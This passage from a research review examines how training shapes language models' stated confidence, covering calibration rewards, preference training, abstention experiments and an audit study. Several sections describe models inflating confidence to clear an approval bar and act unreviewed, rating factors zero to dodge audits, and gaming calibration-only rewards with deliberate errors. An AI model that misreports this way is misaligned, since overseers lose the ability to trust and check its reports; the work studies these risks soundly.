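from answering, which is positive only if p is greater than t. At a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points, so an answer with an 80% chance of being right loses one point on average. A decision to answer now tells the reader that p is above t, though not by how much. They want the threshold in the instructions because a model can't adjust to a penalty it doesn't know about. By contrast, *Why RAGs Hallucinate* (2026) deducts four points per error, which implies a threshold of 80%, without telling the document-search products it tests. Its scores therefore show how cautious those products are by default.

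Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, measured how rewarding only right answers during training affects a model's stated confidence. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, on 20,000 questions adapted from HotpotQA, a test that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. The model's accuracy on HotpotQA rose from 39.7% to 63.0%. They then asked the trained model how confident it was in each answer.

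The model's Brier score and calibration error were both 0.37. Calibration error is the average gap between stated confidence and success rate when answers are grouped by confidence. A right answer had a 50% chance of having a higher stated confidence than a wrong one, counting ties as half, so the stated confidence gave practically no information about which answers were right. Because 37% of the answers were wrong, writing "100%" after every one would produce exactly these figures.

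Training lowered the calibration error on HotpotQA from 0.53 because the model answered more questions correctly while its stated confidence stayed near the top of the scale. On six other tests, where training hardly changed accuracy, the error rose from 0.40 to 0.46.

The trained model still contained some information about which answers were right, but its stated confidence didn't reflect that information. When Damani and colleagues ranked its HotpotQA answers by the probabilities it had assigned to their words, right answers came above wrong ones 72% of the time.

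### Preferences for sounding sure

A computer can't check the answers to most of what people ask a language model, so developers also train on human judgements. People compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which one they will prefer. Training then makes answers with a high predicted reward more likely. Lovén, Do and colleagues (2026), in *The Behavioral Credibility Trilemma*, point out that the usual forms of this reward don't penalise a gap between stated confidence and the truth.

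Even a mild preference for confident wording can make a model much more likely to state high confidence. Suppose people see the same answer with two endings, "90% sure" and "60% sure", and 60% of them prefer the first. In the standard formula, the difference in reward is the logarithm of the odds, ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. Developers usually penalise a model for moving away from its earlier behaviour. With this penalty, the best policy multiplies the earlier odds of "90% sure" against "60% sure" by e raised to the reward difference divided by β, the weight of the penalty. If β is 0.1, those odds rise by a factor of 58.

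Suppose that before training, the model wrote "90% sure" in one in ten doubtful cases and nine in ten clear ones. After training, it will do so in 86% of the doubtful cases and 99.8% of the clear ones. A reader who sees "90% sure" can then infer almost nothing about whether the case was doubtful or clear.

People who can check the answers give a better reward, but the confidence a model learns to state may still be inaccurate. Suppose 70% of them prefer "90% sure" to a lower number when the answer is right, and 40% prefer it when the answer is wrong. Stating the higher number then gains 0.85 in reward if the answer is right and loses 0.41 if it is wrong, so it raises the expected reward whenever the chance of being right is above 32%.

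There is less evidence on how strongly real preferences favour confidence. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) states that people often prefer confident answers to hedged ones and that reward models inherit this preference, but it relies on earlier work for the claim. Damani and colleagues cite a 2023 study by Katherine Tian and colleagues as showing that preference-trained models state confidences that are better calibrated than their internal probabilities, while Lovén and colleagues cite the same study as showing that preference training makes calibration worse. Both descriptions can be true if the training distorts internal probabilities more than stated ones.

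Damani and colleagues also cite work by Jixuan Leng and colleagues (2025) as evidence that well-calibrated models tend to become overconfident after reinforcement learning. Leng and colleagues responded by including stated confidences in the reward model's training. Lovén and colleagues add a 2026 study of 3,075 people, most of whom came to prefer an AI that flattered them because it made them feel understood. This is only indirect evidence about confidence, since an assistant can flatter someone without stating a number.

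Training on another party's reaction can also improve the calibration of a model's stated confidence. LACIE, a 2024 method by Elias Stengel-Eskin and colleagues, bases the reward on how confident a simulated listener becomes in the model's answer. *ConfTuner* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2025) applied LACIE to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Average calibration error fell in all three, though only by 0.04 to 0.07 from starting values of 0.28 to 0.44. The effect of such training therefore depends on what the judge or listener responds to. None of these results shows how much ordinary preference training affects the confidence that the leading models of 2026 state.

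### Correctness minus squared error

Damani and colleagues designed a reward for both answering correctly and stating confidence accurately. The model gets one point if it is right and none if it is wrong, minus the squared error of its stated confidence. At a stated confidence of 80%, a right answer therefore scores 0.96 and a wrong answer scores −0.64.

Rewarding a model only for accurate confidence would be risky, because the model chooses its answer as well as its number. A model that has a 90% chance of being right and says so has an expected Brier penalty of 0.09. It could avoid the penalty by giving an answer it knows is false and stating 0% confidence. The same problem arose with the expert who recommended the worse project because its failure was easier to predict. Damani and colleagues warn that earlier training methods that rewarded only calibration have this weakness.

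Adding the point for correctness solves the problem. The Brier penalty makes honesty the best policy for any given answer, and an honest model expects

p[1 − (1 − p)²] − (1 − p)p² = p².

The expected reward rises with p, the probability that the answer is right, so giving the likelier answer always yields a higher expected reward. The expected reward is 0.36 for an answer with a 60% chance of being right, 0.09 for one with a 30% chance, and zero for a deliberate error.

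Other proper scoring rules can fail here. With the logarithmic score in place of the Brier score, an honest model expects

p + p ln p + (1 − p) ln(1 − p).

When the best available answer has a 50% chance of being right, its expected reward is about −0.19, while a surely wrong answer given with zero confidence earns 0. Deliberately answering wrong scores better whenever the best available answer has less than about a 65% chance of being right. Giving five points for a right answer instead of one would limit the problem to answers with less than about a 2% chance. Damani and colleagues prove that no finite number of points removes it, because the logarithmic penalty has no upper limit.

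The reward doesn't discourage guessing. A guess with a 10% chance of being right receives a reward of 0.01 on average, slightly more than saying "I don't know" with zero confidence. But the guess should now come with a stated confidence of 10%, so readers can decide whether to use it.

This makes the reward closely related to the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed. *Mitigating LLM Hallucination via Behaviorally Calibrated Reinforcement Learning* (2025) derives the same formula by averaging over many thresholds. Suppose each reader accepts an answer only if its stated confidence c is at least their threshold t. If we multiply the points in the threshold scheme by 1 − t, an accepted answer earns 1 − t if right and loses t if wrong. With thresholds spread evenly from 0 to 1, a right answer earns c − c²/2 on average and a wrong one loses c²/2. Doubling both gives exactly the reward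 of Damani and colleagues. In effect, this reward trains a model to state one number for readers with every possible tolerance for error.

The table compares results on HotpotQA with averages over six other tests. "Sorting" is the chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one.

| Version | HotpotQA: right answers | Calibration error | Sorting | Six other tests: right answers | Calibration error | Sorting |
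|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 54% | 53.3% | 0.40 | 54% |
| One point for a right answer | 63.0% | 0.37 | 50% | 53.9% | 0.46 | 50% |
| The same, with a second model supplying the confidence | 63.0% | 0.07 | 66% | 53.9% | 0.24 | 58% |
| Correctness minus squared error | 62.1% | 0.03 | 69% | 56.2% | 0.21 | 68% |

The new reward nearly eliminated calibration error on HotpotQA while barely reducing the number of right answers. The Brier score fell from 0.37 to 0.21, mostly because the model stated lower confidence overall. A model with the same success rate that wrote "62%" after every answer would score about 0.235, so only about 0.025 of the improvement came from giving right answers higher confidence than wrong ones.

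The reward affected calibration more than telling the model to analyze its uncertainty. Damani and colleagues had their model write such an analysis before giving a number. Calibration error on HotpotQA rose only to 0.09 when they dropped this step, but it was still 0.34 when they added the step to the model trained only for right answers.

They also checked whether the confidence numbers were consistent with each other. If a model gives several incompatible answers to the same question on different attempts, its confidences in those answers should not add up to more than 100%. On HotpotQA the sums were close to 100%. On unfamiliar tests they were often higher, though less so than after training for right answers alone.

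Training on 15,000 maths problems gave similar but weaker results. On maths tests, the model trained with the new reward had a calibration error of 0.10, compared with 0.26 for the model trained only to be right. A separate model trained to judge the answers also had a calibration error of 0.10, but it was better at telling right answers from wrong ones, scoring 78% against 67%. On unfamiliar subjects, the model trained with the new reward still had a calibration error of 0.25. A confidence rating that has a clear meaning for the kind of question a model trained on can therefore mislead a reader who asks about something else.

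### Scoring every number at once

Reinforcement learning gives a model feedback only on the confidence numbers it writes. ConfTuner, a method developed by Li and colleagues, adjusts the probabilities of all the numbers on the scale after each answer. The model answers a question and writes the word "Confidence", and the program reads the probability the model assigns to each number from 0 to 100. The training penalty is the average Brier score of these numbers, weighted by their probabilities. If the model gives 90 and 60 a probability of one half each and the answer is wrong, the penalty is 0.5 × 0.81 + 0.5 × 0.36 = 0.585. Shifting probability from 90 to 60, or to any lower number, would reduce the penalty.

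Li and colleagues prove that the expected penalty is lowest when the model gives all its probability to the number nearest its true chance of being right, such as 67 for a chance of 66.7%. Because the model has already written its answer, the penalty doesn't directly reward choosing an answer that is easy to predict.

They trained three models on HotpotQA and tested them on it and four other sets of questions. The table shows calibration errors.

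| Model | HotpotQA, before | HotpotQA, after ConfTuner | All five tests, before | All five, after LACIE | All five, after ConfTuner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.28 | 0.24 | 0.11 |
| Qwen | 0.63 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 0.29 |
| Ministral | 0.68 | 0.10 | 0.44 | 0.37 | 0.19 |

ConfTuner had the lowest average error for every model, but it wasn't the best method in every comparison. It barely changed Qwen's error on grade-school maths. On another test, asking Qwen three times and averaging its confidence ratings worked better than training it with ConfTuner.

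All three models trained with the same strictly proper rule on the same kind of question, yet Qwen's error on those questions was still ten times Llama's. A proper rule determines which number would earn the best score, but the theorem doesn't guarantee that a given amount of training will get a model to write that number.

After training on percentages, the models were also better than untrained ones at separating right from wrong answers when rating their confidence as "high", "medium" or "low". This suggests they had learned more than which digits to write.

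### A reward for acting without approval

A developer may also want an agent that seldom interrupts people for permission. If the agent earns reward for each action it takes without review, and a reviewer uses its stated confidence to decide what to review, training again encourages it to state high confidence. In the overseer model from the section on decisions, this kind of reward inflates the reported confidence. In their trilemma preprint, Lovén and colleagues add the agent's choice of action and examine how training affects it.

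In one model, an agent provably can't always do the most useful thing, state its true chance of success, and act without approval. The three conflict when the most useful action has a chance of success below the approval bar. Suppose the bar is 70% and the best change to a piece of software has a 55% chance of working. The agent can propose it with an honest 55% and be refused, propose it with a false 70%, or propose a smaller change that has a 90% chance of working but does less good.

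An agent can act without approval only if it states a number above the threshold, and honesty requires that number to equal the action's chance of success. The most useful action has a chance of success below the threshold, so the agent must give up acting without approval, honesty, or the most useful action. This is true of any agent facing such a threshold, whatever its rewards, but rewards affect which of the three it gives up.

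The proof also relies on a strict definition of honesty, in which each number must match the chance of success for that particular task. Suppose 40% of an agent's changes have a 55% chance of working and the rest have a 95% chance. If the agent rates every change at 79%, the average, its ratings are perfectly calibrated and all of them meet the threshold. Lovén and colleagues note that these ratings would pass an ordinary calibration check, although the reviewer could not use them to decide which changes to examine.

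Lovén and colleagues show how training can lead an agent to exaggerate without a plan to do so. Suppose an agent's reports for a certain kind of task scatter evenly around its true chance of success. A report ten points too high and one ten points too low are equally inaccurate, but only the high one might reach the threshold for approval. High reports therefore receive more reward on average, so training raises the average report. The paper proves that this happens for any positive reward for approval, provided that the scatter is symmetric and follows a bell curve or a similar shape.

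How far training moves the average stated confidence depends on how much the model's reports vary. Suppose, as in the earlier software example, that the chance of success is 50%, the threshold for approval is 70%, and the value of approval is 0.09 times the weight on accuracy. If the reports have a standard deviation of 10 points, about 2% of them reach the threshold at the start, and training can raise the average to about 67%. If the standard deviation is 3 points, practically none reach it. Training then almost never rewards exaggeration, so the reports stay near 50%, even though an agent that understood the rule would report 70%.

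The result is also less general than the phrase "any positive reward" suggests. Real percentages stop at 0 and 100, which can make the scatter lopsided. Lovén and colleagues give examples where the lopsided scatter leaves the average honest or even lowers it.

### Choosing the best of 32 samples

To test their predictions, Lovén and colleagues gave Qwen-2.5-7B 100 tasks in arithmetic, factual knowledge and programming. For each task, they collected 32 answers in each of five runs. A program selected the answer with the highest score. The score was minus the squared error of the answer's confidence, plus a bonus if that confidence passed a threshold. They tested 540 combinations of bonus, threshold, number of answers to choose from and run.

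Suppose two samples contain the same wrong answer, one with a confidence of 65% and the other with 72%. Without a bonus, the program picks the first because its squared error is lower (0.42 versus 0.52). With a bonus of 0.25 for reaching 70% confidence, it picks the second.

When the program chose among all 32 answers without a bonus, the average Brier score was about half that of a single answer (0.27 against 0.55). With the largest bonus, the score was 41% worse than without one. On tasks too hard for the model, 66% of the selected confidences were within ten points above a 70% bar, compared with 19% without selection. When the program selected answers at random, the bonus made no difference and confidences no longer clustered just above the bar. Two other small models, from Google and 01.AI, showed the same pattern.

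Lovén and colleagues report effect sizes from 1.10, for the effect of the largest bonus on the Brier score, to 5.35. An effect size of 1 means the average difference equals one standard deviation. The 5.35 measures how much more the model overstated its chances on hard tasks than on easy ones. The researchers caution that it is inflated because it compares individual answers instead of tasks. Random selection gave an even larger value, 6.47, so the figure reflects the model's existing overconfidence on hard tasks and isn't evidence that rewarding approval causes exaggeration. They also report that they revised two of their five tests after setting the original plan, and they published both versions.

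The researchers measured confidence as an average of the probabilities the model gave to the words it wrote. They had first asked the model to state a number, but it stated 100% for 93% of the selected answers and 95% for the rest, whatever the task. The program that selected the answers also contained the bonus it was meant to respond to, so the direction of the main results follows almost automatically. The experiment does show that ordinary samples from a model vary enough for a modest bonus to have a large effect.

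Selection resembles one step of training, but it leaves the model unchanged and can only choose from what the model already produces. In training, Damani and colleagues also drew 32 answers to each question and scored them, but their program then made the better-scoring answers more likely, so the next 32 came from the changed model. Repeated many times, this can produce numbers that the original model hardly ever wrote, and the habit of giving them can spread to tasks outside the training data.

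Lovén and colleagues leave open whether training would reproduce the pattern they found with selection. A model that writes "100%" after nearly every answer would be a poor test, because it already clears any bar and a reward for approval can't raise its numbers further. A better test would train a model with the reward used by Damani and colleagues, add a bonus for clearing a bar, and check whether the model's stated confidence starts to cluster at that bar.

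### Exaggeration without a motive

Lovén and colleagues use the calculating agent as shorthand for where training pushes the numbers, much as rewarding red fills the urn with red balls. They do not claim that a trained model works out its chance of success and then decides to overstate it. Calling such a model strategic describes the result of training, not what the model represents.

Suppose two agents both write 70% whenever their chance of success is between 40% and 70%. One has calculated that this benefits it, and the other acquired the habit in training without representing any benefit. Someone reading a single report learns the same from either agent, because the information in a report depends on when the agent gives it, not why.

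The two agents behave differently once the incentives change. If the overseer announces that the approval threshold is now 80%, the calculating agent starts writing 80% when it benefits from doing so. The other keeps writing 70%, and the overseer refuses its changes. If the overseer says that approval no longer depends on the number, the calculating agent reports honestly and the other keeps exaggerating. In the notation r = f(p, b), the second agent's b is the payoff from its training, whatever the current user offers. Experiments that state a payoff in the prompt can help show which agent a model resembles.

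An overseer can correct for the numbers a model states out of habit. A model that doesn't react to the overseer's rule won't react to his corrections either, so he can compare its past numbers with what happened and adjust for the difference, except where the model gives the same number for different chances of success. The correction lasts until the developer trains the model again.

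## Whether a model's stated confidence matches its internal signals and its choices

Training can lead a model to state a level of confidence that doesn't match the information it has. Measuring the mismatch requires another indication of how confident the model is. In the urn experiments, researchers could use the odds they had told participants. But no one has told a model the odds that its answer to a tax law question is right, so researchers have to estimate its confidence from what happens inside the model or from what it does.

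### Rival measures of confidence

A language model writes by giving a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. If it answers "B" to a multiple-choice question after giving "B" a 60% probability, the token probability of its answer is 60%. This works well as a measure of the model's confidence when the answer is a single letter. In a free answer, the model spreads its probability over "Paris", "It's Paris" and "The capital is Paris", so each may have a low probability only because the same answer can be worded in several ways.

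Asking the same question several times avoids this problem. A model's wording is usually partly random, so a program can collect ten answers, group those that mean the same and measure how much they agree. A common measure is semantic entropy, −Σ q ln q, where q is each group's share of the answers. It is zero if all ten agree, 0.33 if one differs and 0.69 if they split five to five.

A probe is a simple classifier that takes a model's activations as input, the numbers the model computes internally as it processes a question. Researchers record the activations for many questions and train the probe to predict something, such as whether the model's answer will be right. A probe can pick up information that the model never uses. Probing also requires access to the model's internals, whereas anyone can ask a model to rate its confidence or ask it the same question ten times.

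None of these measures defines the model's credence. A model that has learned a popular mistake may give it a high token probability and repeat it ten times out of ten. Stated confidence can therefore agree with an internal measure and still be inaccurate. But if the measures disagree widely, they can't all represent the same state.

### How closely the measures agree

*When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability in 30 open models from the Llama, Mistral and Qwen families, most of them small. The models answered multiple-choice questions from eight tests, on subjects from grammar to general knowledge, and rated their confidence from 0 to 10. Across individual answers, the average correlation between stated confidence and token probability was only 0.135. Using the same conversion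 as for employees' self-ratings, this means that of two answers, the one with the higher stated confidence also had the higher token probability about 54% of the time.

The correlation rose to 0.48 when the researchers averaged both measures for each combination of model, test and prompt. Much of this correlation arose because instruction-tuned models, which developers have trained further to follow requests, scored higher on both measures than base models, which have had only pretraining. Among the instruction-tuned models alone, the correlation between the averages was practically zero.

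Pooling explains much of the weak agreement between stated confidence and token probability. Many models rate nearly everything between 8 and 10, and larger instruction-tuned models also give most of their answers a token probability close to 100%, so neither measure varies much. Newer models don't necessarily do better. The correlation was 0.34 for the Qwen2.5 models and 0.22 for the Qwen3 models. In the 14-billion-parameter base models, the standard deviation of the ratings fell from 1.23 points in Qwen2.5 to 0.71 in Qwen3.

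Agreement between stated confidence and an internal signal doesn't guarantee accurate answers. The task in one of the eight tests was to identify which altered name of a band or film is a joke, such as "the polling stones". Accuracy was fairly low, but the two measures agreed comparatively well. Zhang and colleagues suggest that both may track how familiar a name looks, which doesn't help in recognising a joke.

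On two tests with free-form answers, the study compared stated confidence with semantic entropy instead. For the ten instruction-tuned Llama and Mistral models, the correlations average 0.40 on trivia questions and 0.08 on questions about a passage of text. So a model's stated confidence can partly reflect the consistency of its answers on one kind of question and barely reflect it on another.

Ghosh, Kumar and Garg (2026), in *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models*, compared stated confidence with probes and repeated samples. They gave factual and mathematical questions to five Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. Their probes predicted whether a model's sampled answers would disagree. Before any adjustment, the correlation between stated confidence and the probes was 0.09.

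They then recalibrated the measures for each combination of model and test, and checked them against the right answers. The table covers the 842 questions with all three measures. The models answered 28% of these correctly, so the first row shows the score for stating 28% every time.

| Measure | Calibration error | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 28% for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.202 |
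| Stated confidence | 0.037 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.050 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement among ten samples | 0.070 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

Of the three real measures, stated confidence has the lowest calibration error but the worst Brier score. Like Version A in the first section, it stays near the overall success rate and barely separates right answers from wrong ones. In nine of the ten combinations of model and test, the recalibrated figure never rose above 50%. Agreement among samples has twice the resolution of stated confidence, so its Brier score is better despite its larger calibration error, but it takes about ten times as much computing.

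Even a weak signal can be useful, though. Zhang and colleagues asked GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, each multiple-choice question 16 times. The most common answer was right 73.1% of the time. Weighting each answer by its stated confidence raised this to 78.3%. They present this as an illustration with one model. Weighting can help even when the confidence numbers aren't calibrated, as long as right answers tend to get somewhat higher numbers than wrong ones.

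### How much the wording matters

Ghosh and colleagues measured the model's confidence in three ways. They asked it for a number from 0 to 100, for one of five labels from "certain" to "no idea", and for a choice between answering and passing, where a right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass scored zero. If all three measured the same underlying confidence, the results should correlate, and the researchers had set 0.60 in advance as the minimum correlation. The correlation was 0.13 between the number and the labels, 0.25 between the labels and the choice to answer, and −0.07 between the number and the choice to answer.

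The models stated a confidence of 90 or more in 13,121 of 15,000 cases, which left little variation for the other measures to match. But the models also passed in more than a quarter of those cases, which doesn't fit the confidence they stated. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected score of 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7 points, and passing is the better choice only when confidence is below two thirds.

Even a sentence unrelated to the question can change a model's stated confidence. Zhang and colleagues put short remarks before the questions they gave to three models with seven or eight billion parameters. Some remarks criticised the model's last answer, some praised it, and others were nonsense, such as a claim to have discussed philosophy with a toaster. Another version told the model to make its stated confidence reflect its internal probabilities.

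| Added text | Average stated confidence (0–10) | Correlation with token probability |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.43 | 0.27 |
| Criticism | 8.61 | 0.15 |
| Praise | 8.81 | 0.13 |
| Irrelevant remark | 8.65 | 0.18 |
| Instruction to match internal probabilities | 8.40 | 0.22 |

All three kinds of remark, including criticism, raised stated confidence. The instruction to match internal probabilities had no clear effect on either measure. The remarks moved the averages by at most four points on a 100-point scale, but they reduced the correlations by a third to a half. A uniform shift would have left the correlations unchanged, so the remarks must have affected some ratings more than others, and subtracting the average effect wouldn't correct individual ratings.

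The confidence ratings in a prompt's examples also affect the ratings a model gives. When Zhang and colleagues showed base models two worked examples with the same confidence rating, the models' own ratings bunched together. An example with a very high rating pushed the models' ratings towards 8, 9 and 10. The best results came from two middling ratings that differed slightly, such as 5 and 6.

None of these changes in wording involved a payoff. A rating can therefore have a fixed meaning in the sense used so far, that it stays the same when only the payoff varies, and still depend on the wording of the prompt. It is much safer to compare ratings from the same prompt than ratings from different prompts.

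### Does confidence guide the choice to answer?

A signal is more plausibly a model's confidence if the model acts on it than if only researchers can read it. In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested whether models act on such a signal, using 1,000 difficult factual questions with four options each. The models first had to choose one of the four. The researchers recorded the token probability of each choice and asked separately for a stated confidence. They then repeated the questions with a fifth option, which let the model abstain.

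This order gives a measure of confidence from before the model could abstain. GPT-4o's token probabilities were far too extreme, so Kumaran and colleagues corrected them by dividing the log-odds by 4.1, a figure they chose using a separate set of questions. With two options, that would turn 99% into about 75%.

When it had to choose, GPT-4o answered 63.7% of the questions correctly. When a fifth option let it abstain, it did so on 56.6%. Its earlier confidence predicted which questions it would skip. Ten points more confidence lowered the chance of abstaining by about 12 points, and at 77% confidence it was equally likely to answer or abstain. The question's general difficulty, its topic and the ease of finding relevant documents added little to what confidence already predicted. The other models in the main analysis, from Google, DeepSeek and Alibaba, behaved similarly.

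Stated confidence also helped predict abstention in every model, beyond what token probability could predict alone. This is surprising because stated confidence was worse than token probability at separating right answers from wrong ones. Kumaran and colleagues conclude that each measure reflects only part of a richer internal state.

But GPT-4o's decisions to answer or abstain followed its confidence only loosely. It got 69.1% of the questions it chose to answer right, only five points more than when it had to answer everything. In the first round, a right answer had higher confidence than a wrong one about 90% of the time. A rough calculation with bell curves suggests that if GPT-4o had answered only the 43% of questions on which it had been most confident, it would have got more than 90% of them right. The prompt may partly explain this, because it falsely warned that some questions might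 have no correct option, which gave GPT-4o reasons to abstain besides doubt about its first choice.

To test whether internal confidence affects how often a model abstains, the researchers changed activations inside Gemma 3 27B, an open Google model. They averaged its activations on 25 questions where it had been confident and on 25 where it had not, then subtracted the second average from the first. Adding this difference to the activations while the model read new questions should make it more confident, and subtracting it should make it less confident. Abstention ranged from 66.5% with the strongest shift towards low confidence to 7.0% with the strongest shift towards high confidence.

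The swing is large, but it's less clear that confidence in the answer caused it. Kumaran and colleagues defined a confident case by the gap between the probability of the best answer and the probability of abstaining. Gemma always chose the most probable option, so this gap also measures how close it was to abstaining. Pushing the activations towards a wider gap could make Gemma more willing to answer without making it any surer of the answer. The researchers attribute about two thirds of the effect to probability moving from abstention to the real options, but that shift is nearly the same thing as the change in behaviour it is meant to explain. The prediction from the first round is cleaner evidence, though it can't establish a cause by itself.

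### Raising the penalty for a wrong answer

A model should skip the questions it is least confident about, and skip more of them when the penalty for a wrong answer is higher. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) varied that penalty in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* They told ten models released in 2025, in the prompt, that a right answer earned one point, abstaining earned nothing and a wrong answer lost λ points. As with the thresholds that Kalai and colleagues proposed, answering has a better expected score than abstaining only when confidence is above a set level. Here that level is λ/(1 + λ), which is 9% when the penalty is 0.1, 91% when it is 10 and 99% when it is 100.

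The models' stated confidence hardly changed with the penalty. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions, each model's average confidence at penalties of 10 or more was within two points of its average over all penalties. This is appropriate, because the penalty doesn't change how likely an answer is to be right. Some of the people who judged striped patterns made the mistake of becoming more confident in an answer when it was worth more points.

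The abstention rate also barely changed as the penalty for wrong answers rose, although abstaining more would have improved the models' expected scores. Models that stated an average confidence of 70% or 80% still answered almost every question, even when the penalty was so high that they should have answered only if they were at least 99% confident. An answer with a 75% chance of being right loses 1.75 points on average at a penalty of 10, and more than 24 points at a penalty of 100. Telling models to use their stated confidence when deciding whether to answer made almost no difference.

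Wang and colleagues then calculated how the models would have scored if a program had made the decision for them by comparing their stated confidence with the threshold. The table gives results for five of the models on Humanity's Last Exam at penalties of 10 or more. The scores are points per question divided by 1 + λ, which makes scores at different penalties comparable.

| Model | Average stated confidence | Score with its own decisions | Score with the rule applied |
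|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89% | −0.52 | −0.17 |
| GPT-5 mini | 67% | −0.54 | −0.09 |
| GPT-5 nano | 51% | −0.69 | −0.00 |
| DeepSeek-V3.2, reasoning | 76% | −0.61 | −0.03 |
| Qwen3-Next, reasoning | 94% | −0.79 | −0.37 |

Applying the rule helped every model, which Wang and colleagues take as evidence that the numbers contained useful information. But even with the rule, all ten models scored below zero, the score a model would have received for abstaining on every question. At these penalties, the stated numbers were useful mainly for deciding when not to answer, and they were often too high even for that. Gemini 3 Flash was overconfident by about 50 points. On GPQA Diamond, an easier science test, the rule also helped, and most of the models scored above zero over the full range of penalties.

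Wang and colleagues acknowledge that a model might decide whether to answer using an inner confidence that its stated number doesn't capture. That could explain a high rate of answering at one penalty. It can't easily explain why the rate stayed the same when the confidence required to justify answering rose from 9% to 99%, unless the model was practically certain of nearly all its answers. On a test where most of those answers were wrong, that inner confidence would itself be badly calibrated.

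### How the two results fit together

The findings of Kumaran and colleagues and of Wang and colleagues are compatible, although they seem to conflict. Under an instruction that stayed the same, GPT-4o was more likely to skip the questions on which it had been less confident. The models in the penalty experiment did not skip more questions when the stakes rose. A model can do both if its confidence determines which questions it skips first and something other than the stakes determines how many it skips.

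Kumaran and colleagues also told the models what confidence to require before answering, from 0% to 100% in steps of ten. Abstention then depended strongly on the instructed threshold as well as on the models' confidence. So at least some models can adjust their threshold when told what it should be. When they are given a penalty instead, they have to work out the threshold themselves. The calculation is easy, and two of Wang and colleagues' models were built for step-by-step reasoning, so inability to do it is an unlikely explanation. A habit of always answering, acquired in training that gave no credit for abstaining, seems more plausible.

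The choice of models and prompts may explain some of the difference. Kumaran and colleagues excluded Llama 3.1 70B from their analyses because it abstained on only 4% of questions, and the models in the penalty experiment behaved similarly. Under the first version of the threshold instruction, Gemma abstained on fewer than 5% of questions until the required confidence reached 80%, and on only about a third above that. The researchers had another model write 20 paraphrases of the instruction and used the one that made Gemma abstain every time at a threshold of 100%. Their results show what a model can do with a suitable prompt, while the penalty experiment is closer to what a user would get by describing the stakes.

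A fairer comparison would give the same models the same questions under two equivalent instructions, such as "you lose ten points for a wrong answer" and "answer only if you are at least 91% sure". If only the second changed their behaviour, users could solve much of the problem by converting penalties into thresholds themselves. The threshold would then matter more than the penalty attached to it in Kalai and colleagues' proposal to put a confidence threshold in test instructions.

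### Telling a model which report pays

The penalty applied to the answer, so a model had nothing to gain by changing its stated number. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026; not the group that compared 30 models) studied reports that do affect the model's reward in *How the Audit Rule Shapes Faithful Factor Explanations in LLMs*. Instead of stating its confidence, a model answers a question and then rates, from 0 to 1, how much each part of the input influenced its answer.

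A program can check a model's rating of how much a factor influenced its answer by changing that factor and seeing whether the answer changes. If the question describes two job candidates, for example, the program can change one candidate's race. The factor's true influence is the share of such changes that alter the answer. The program estimates this share from three trials, and the model's score falls by the squared difference between its rating and the estimate.

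Checking every factor takes a lot of work, so an auditor might concentrate on those that the model rates as important. Zhang and colleagues show that this rewards the model for understating a factor's influence. Suppose that two factors each have a true influence of 0.5 and the auditor can check one, using three trials. An honest rating of 0.5 loses 0.5 × 0.5/3, or 0.083, on average, because three trials give only a rough estimate. If the chance of a check is proportional to the rating, a model that rates both factors at zero avoids checks and loses nothing. If the auditor instead picks a factor at random, rating both at zero loses 0.25 + 0.083 = 0.333 on average, and the honest rating has the lowest average loss.

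The score is proper in both cases, but under the proportional rule the report also determines whether anyone applies the score. Confidence ratings would have the same problem if a reviewer scored answers more often when the model reported high confidence.

The researchers put this choice to five recent models from Alibaba and DeepSeek. Each model chose from a list of reports that included the truthful one, one with every rating at zero and one with every rating high. The researchers told the models to maximise their expected reward and described how the auditor would choose what to check. When the list also showed the expected reward for each report, the models switched almost completely from the all-zero report when checks followed the ratings to the truthful report when checks were random. Without the listed rewards, they adapted much less to the auditor's rule and chose the truthful report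 far less often.

When the prompt displayed the rewards, a model only had to follow the instruction to find the largest number in a list. The result shows that these models will give up a truthful report when instructed to, but not that they would look for a better-rewarded lie unprompted. The version that didn't display the rewards is closer to ordinary use, where a company may explain how it audits a model but won't calculate the reward for each lie. The models adapted so little in that version that they seem unlikely to discover such incentives for themselves. When they played repeated rounds and saw their scores, however, they more often rated influential factors zero under the proportional rule. The effect was clearest in the two strongest models, over 20 rounds.

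Reserving part of the audit for random checks reduces the temptation to misreport. In the example with two factors, reporting truthfully is better than reporting zeros once more than a quarter of the checks are random. Zhang and colleagues used the influences they had measured to calculate the best reports for an ideal agent, and found that making 10% of the checks random was enough to make about 98% of its ratings truthful.

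### Does a model know itself better than an observer does?

A model can give a false report even without an incentive. One of the models in the audit study, asked how many copies of a Roald Dahl story had sold, replied that the text didn't give the number. It rated one of the ten paragraphs as decisive and the rest as irrelevant, although changing any of the ten altered its answer. The researchers had asked for an honest rating and offered no reward, so the model probably couldn't identify what its answer depended on.

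Accurate reports don't prove self-knowledge either. A model that gives low confidence on obscure questions may be using information about its own state, or it may have learned that obscure questions are hard for every model. To tell these apart, researchers can train models A and B on the same record of A's past behaviour, then test how well each predicts what A will do in new cases. If A predicts itself better than B does, it must be using information that B couldn't learn from the record.

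Felix Binder and colleagues ran this test in *Looking Inward* (2025). One task was to predict whether a model's answer to a question would favour the short or the long term. GPT-4, GPT-4o and Llama 3 models predicted their own behaviour better than other models did, even after the researchers deliberately changed that behaviour. The advantage disappeared on more complex tasks.

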